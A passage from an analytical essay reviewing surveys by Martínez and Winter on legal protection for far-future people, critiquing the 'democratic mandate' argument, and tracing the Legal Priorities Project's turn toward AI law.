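Nobody appears to have repeated the feasibility questions with legal academics or with the forecasters Martínez and Winter suggested. Their ten-country survey, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*, instead asked laypeople about protection, standing and the priority of future people's interests. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) asked 85 legal professionals about other topics, such as whether human-level AI is likely in the near term and whether AI will replace entry-level lawyers.

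## How the results were used and retested, 2021 to 2026

Winter discussed the survey on the Hear This Idea podcast in October 2021, two months after the working paper came out. He favoured the courts because future people cannot vote and, more practically, because almost everyone else working on the long-term future was already concentrating on legislators. "I'm not sure about this," he added. The survey gave only weak support for favouring the courts, since barely half of the legal academics saw a basis for far-future people to sue.

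The law professor John Bliss reports in *Existential Advocacy* (2024) that the Legal Priorities Project hired a Costa Rican human rights attorney, a Dutch judge and an American public interest lawyer to form a litigation team. The team later shifted towards advising on legislation and regulation, a route Winter had thought was overcrowded.

The World Lawyers' Pledge on Climate Action, a climate lawyers' group, first published the review of the survey that the Environmental Law Institute reprinted. The reviewer predicted more success for suits on behalf of future generations and called the survey evidence for "law as a transformative force in the climate crisis". The survey is evidence only that legal academics believe in such a force. A lawyer deciding whether to bring a case would learn more from the judgments, some of which have favored the claimants and some of which have not.

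No court, legislature or government appears to have relied on the survey. Its known uses are in commentary, scholarship and its authors' own arguments.

### The survey of US adults

The first retest appeared in November 2021. Martínez and Winter put similar questions to US adults, recruited through the "representative sample" option on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded eight of the 1,069 participants for failing a multiplication problem meant to detect inattention, leaving 1,061.

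The respondents rated how much the law protects each of nine groups and how much it should. They then said whether each group includes at least some "persons" whom the law should protect, and whether the group should have the right to sue in at least some cases.

| Group | Current protection | Desired protection | Includes some persons | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |
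| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| Non-human animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| People not yet born, up to 100 years from now | 34 | 70 | 64% | 44% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 39 | 68 | 80% | 71% |
| Unions | 50 | 68 | 75% | 82% |
| People more than 100 years from now | 25 | 63 | 62% | 41% |
| Sentient artificial intelligence | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |

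The main pattern among the academics also appeared among US adults, who wanted far-future people to have about as much protection (63) as they thought people in their own country already had (62).

The level of support is less impressive. Far-future people ranked seventh of the nine groups in desired protection, slightly behind unions, and most respondents would not let them sue. At least a fifth of the sample thought some far-future people are persons but did not endorse a right to sue, perhaps because they could not picture how someone unborn would go to court.

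The US survey also supports the suggestion that some academics were thinking of today's children when they judged standing for people living within 100 years. It specified people "not yet born", and support was only three points lower for people living more than 100 years from now, compared with 17 points lower among the academics. The comparison is rough, because the academics judged whether existing law offers a basis for standing and the US adults judged whether people *should* be able to sue.

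Sentient AI, which the survey defined as AI capable of feeling pleasure and pain, had the least support of any group for personhood and standing to sue. Liberals favoured more protection for it than conservatives did and were more willing to consider some sentient AI a person, but the two did not differ significantly on standing. The academics also showed little support for sentient AI, and wanted less protection for it than for animals or the environment.

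The AI results also bear on the claim that the law neglects far-future people more than any other group. Martínez and Winter compared the ratio of desired to current protection across groups and found no significant difference between far-future people and sentient AI. The ratio for sentient AI was high because respondents thought the law gave it so little protection, even though they wanted less protection for it than for almost any other group.

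The US survey helps check the first one because its recruitment method is known, its data are public and its respondents are not lawyers. But it covers a single English-speaking country, respondents could give every group a high score, and it has no questions about what law can achieve.

### The "common sense" argument

In August 2022, Martinez and Winter combined the two surveys into an argument about what advocates should do. It runs roughly as follows:

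1. Legal academics and US adults think the law should protect far-future people much more than it does.
2. Legal academics think the law can do this in feasible and predictable ways.
3. These views hold across politics, gender, age and other divisions.
4. Legal longtermism is therefore common sense, contrary to what its supporters had assumed.
5. So advocates should worry less about winning people over to the principles and more about turning the principles into policy.

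They cautiously presented the fifth step as "one possible takeaway" and said people accept the principles "at least on an abstract level". They were bolder in their last sentence, where they called legal longtermism "a democratic mandate".

Both surveys support the first premise, that law should do more to protect future generations. The evidence for the second, that law can do more, comes only from the academics, so "common sense" describes the first premise better than the second.

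Someone can agree that the law should protect people in 2150 and still oppose every bill that would do it. The US survey provides a small test of this, because only 41% of respondents would grant far-future people standing, the specific legal power to bring a lawsuit. Supporters could fairly reply that a lawsuit is an odd thing to give the unborn and that the public may prefer some other form of protection. Martínez and Winter had suggested the same about sentient AI, for which respondents also wanted more protection but rejected lawsuits. Advocates would still need to find out which policies the public does want before they could turn support for the principle into policy.

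Neither survey mentioned what people alive now might have to give up to protect future generations, such as money for a fuel tax or a pandemic prevention fund, or the profits from a line of research that is banned. The 2022 essay lists several biases that might keep people from acting on their concern for the future, including present bias (overvaluing immediate rewards) and scope insensitivity (failing to care more about a problem when it is larger). It recommends designing laws and institutions to account for them.

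This assumes that the concern is strong and that the biases keep people from acting on it. A voter who wants more protection for people in 2150 and then rejects a fuel tax may have present bias or may simply care more about the fuel bill, and it is impossible to tell which from the surveys. A law that limits voters' choices would help those with present bias get what they want, but it would overrule those who care more about the fuel bill.

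These results are not a mandate. Voters give a mandate by choosing between programmes that compete for the same money, and respondents to the two surveys did not have to make that choice. The academics are also not an electorate, and the US adults, who come closer to one, ranked far-future people near the bottom.

Martínez and Winter also pointed to the growing number of constitutions that mention future generations as a sign that policymakers were coming to support protecting them. But 62% of those constitutions mention future generations alongside the environment, 35% alongside natural resources, and 22% on their own. Much of this constitutional language is environmental law, which people can support without any view about existential risk.

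The advice to advocates still holds in a weaker form. They probably don't need to persuade people that future generations deserve some protection, but they still need to persuade them that this protection is worth making sacrifices for.

### A tiebreaker for judges

Ten days after the essay, Winter and Christoph Bublitz proposed in *In Dubio Pro Futura* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that when the law allows several equally acceptable answers and no other rule settles the choice, a court should choose the answer that best serves humanity's long-term interests. The title, Latin for "when in doubt, for the future", adapts the criminal law rule that doubt about the facts favours the defendant.

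The rule creates no rights for future people. Bublitz and Winter argue that it takes no rights from the parties, because each side in such a case is entitled only to one of the acceptable answers. The rule does lower one side's chance of winning, but they prefer that to leaving the outcome to influences such as a judge's politics or the time of day. Judges would need to know which outcome is better for humanity, so the proposal includes an expert council to advise them.

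Bublitz and Winter base their case on three arguments rather than on the survey: people affected by a decision deserve consideration in it, the rule would have good consequences, and we may have duties to later generations. They also say that "legal stakeholders" increasingly accept such duties, but a single survey could not establish that trend.

### The ten-country survey

The largest retest, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*, came out in May 2025. Martínez and Winter surveyed 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of these countries (Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Spain) have civil law systems, which were largely absent from the survey of academics.

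Participants widely supported increasing legal protection for future people. They also supported extending personhood and standing to at least some people in the near and far future. In some scenarios about national and international lawmaking, they put the interests of future people ahead of those of people alive now.

These scenarios address the biggest weakness of the earlier ratings, because participants had to put one group's interests first. The scenarios are still hypothetical, and participants gave up nothing by siding with future people. The word "some" also implies that in other scenarios future people did not come first, and a legislator would want to know what made the difference.

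The result on standing is somewhat at odds with the 41% support among US adults in 2021. People in the other countries may be more willing to let future generations sue, or the wording about "some subset" of future people may have made agreement easier. "Widely endorse" could also include support below a majority in some countries. In any case, support for standing seems less settled than support for protection in general.

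The sample averages about 294 people per country, which gives a margin of error of around six points in each. It leaves out India and China, where about a third of humanity lives, and includes only one African country. The participants were laypeople, so the results don't show what legal academics in Chile or South Korea think.

### The chapter that combines the studies

Martínez and Winter bring their findings together in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, a 2025 open-access volume edited by Greaves and colleagues, with contributions from supporters and critics of longtermism. The chapter had circulated as a working paper since February 2023. It concludes that experts and laypeople, whatever their gender, culture or politics, broadly agree that law can and should do far more for the long-term future.

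Similar results from different samples make it unlikely that the basic pattern is an accident of who answered. They are weaker evidence that the questions were sound, because the same two researchers designed the surveys, and the US one borrowed its wording from the survey of academics. If people exaggerate their concern for the future on a 0-to-100 scale because a high rating requires no sacrifice, they will do so in each survey that uses it. A different team could run a harder test by asking people to divide a fixed budget between present and future.

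The chapter also says that the studies bear on the *validity* of legal longtermism as a theory of law. Lay opinion does so only if what ordinary people think should help shape legal doctrine and policy. Martínez and Winter call this premise the "folk law thesis" in their paper on US adults, and they acknowledge considerable debate over it. Someone who rejects the thesis can accept all the survey results and still think legal longtermism is false.

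### How the advocates choose their goals

Bliss studied the people behind this research as well as their arguments. He interviewed 53 legal and political advocates who work on existential risk, and over five months in 2021 and 2022 he observed 59 online meetings of the Legal Priorities Project. He discloses that he joined the group's discussions of strategy, came to agree that its work was useful, and invited participants to comment on a draft.

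He cites the survey near the start of his article as an early sign that the legal profession might be receptive to work on existential risk. This reads slightly more into the survey than it supports, since a professor can think legal mechanisms exist without wanting to work on them.

Unlike most public interest lawyers, who start with a cause, these advocates first ask which cause to take up. They borrow this method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They look for problems that affect many people severely, that others neglect and that someone could feasibly reduce. The survey's questions loosely match these tests, covering desired protection (importance), current protection (neglect) and legal mechanisms (feasibility).

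The group focused first on engineered pandemics and later on AI, although the academics had more confidence in law's power over climate change than over either. At first the group also thought AI less tractable than other risks, but it changed its mind as new opportunities for legal and political action appeared.

The advocates Bliss met acted as though they still had people to persuade. One guessed that 99.5% of policymakers don't realistically think humans could go extinct in the next century. Another described lawmakers who had "crocodiles closer to the boat", meaning more immediate problems. A member of the project taught an eleven-week course to about 60 law students in Nairobi, some of whom initially found longtermism "almost ridiculous" beside poverty, hunger and corruption. By his account, the students ended up rating far-future people as the cause deserving the greatest concern.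 Students who choose such a course are not typical, and he was judging his own teaching. Even so, the change he reported suggests that longtermism was not already common sense to these students when the course began.

### Answering to people who do not exist yet

Some of Bliss's interviewees doubted that they could "represent" future generations, who cannot give a lawyer instructions as tenants can. One proposed the term "internal accountability", meaning that advocates answer to the quality of their own moral reasoning. Some participants worried that advocates would judge that reasoning too generously.

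Moral views also change. A reader who commented on the 2022 essay objected that laws to "protect the future" assume later people will share our values, and cited changing attitudes to homosexuality and drugs. Bliss's interviewees reasonably answered that future people will almost certainly want to survive, meet their basic needs and make their own choices, so the safest course is to prevent irreversible disasters. This answer works well for extinction but gives much less guidance on ordinary legislation, where reasonable people disagree about what later generations would want.

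Most of the advocates thought they should also answer to living people. One disagreed, saying that following the prevailing values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", because people are biased against thinking about unlikely risks and distant generations. That view is hard to combine with an appeal to a democratic mandate, because an advocate who would ignore public opposition to protecting the future cannot get much authority from public support for it.

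Critics of the wider movement say that it diverts attention from people suffering now to the fantasies of wealthy technologists. The criticism intensified in late 2022 with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor later convicted of fraud. Bliss thinks much of it came from people who knew little about the advocates. He points out that extinction would kill people alive today, and that effective altruists still gave more money to global health and poverty than to anything else.

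Bliss still takes part of the criticism seriously. The advocates were disproportionately white, male and from elite universities, which he suggests may have made them less alert to present oppression. Participants reported that some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk because these seemed to distract from their people's immediate problems. Some advocates checked their own spending by reminding themselves that the $5,000 an event cost might instead have saved a child's life.

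### From future generations to AI

In its 2022 annual report, the Legal Priorities Project still aimed to raise awareness of "our concern for the long-term future" and build a field that shared it. Its successor, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), works only on AI. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that after looking at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the group became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and that rigorous legal research on it was lacking.

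The institute now has teams for US policy, EU law and longer-range research, such as how to build AI systems that obey the law. Its stated mission is to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age ...", with no reference to future generations. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* records growth from 20 to 28 staff that year. Winter advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI and testified before the European Parliament.

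Martínez and Winter continued to publish on whether people born in 2150 should have legal standing and what a constitution should promise them. The organisation they had founded moved into AI, the field where the legal academics in the 2021 survey had the least confidence in law. Preventing an AI catastrophe doesn't require answering those questions about standing and constitutions, though a longtermist could see it as the same work with a narrower focus, because AI is one of the risks that most threaten people in the far future.
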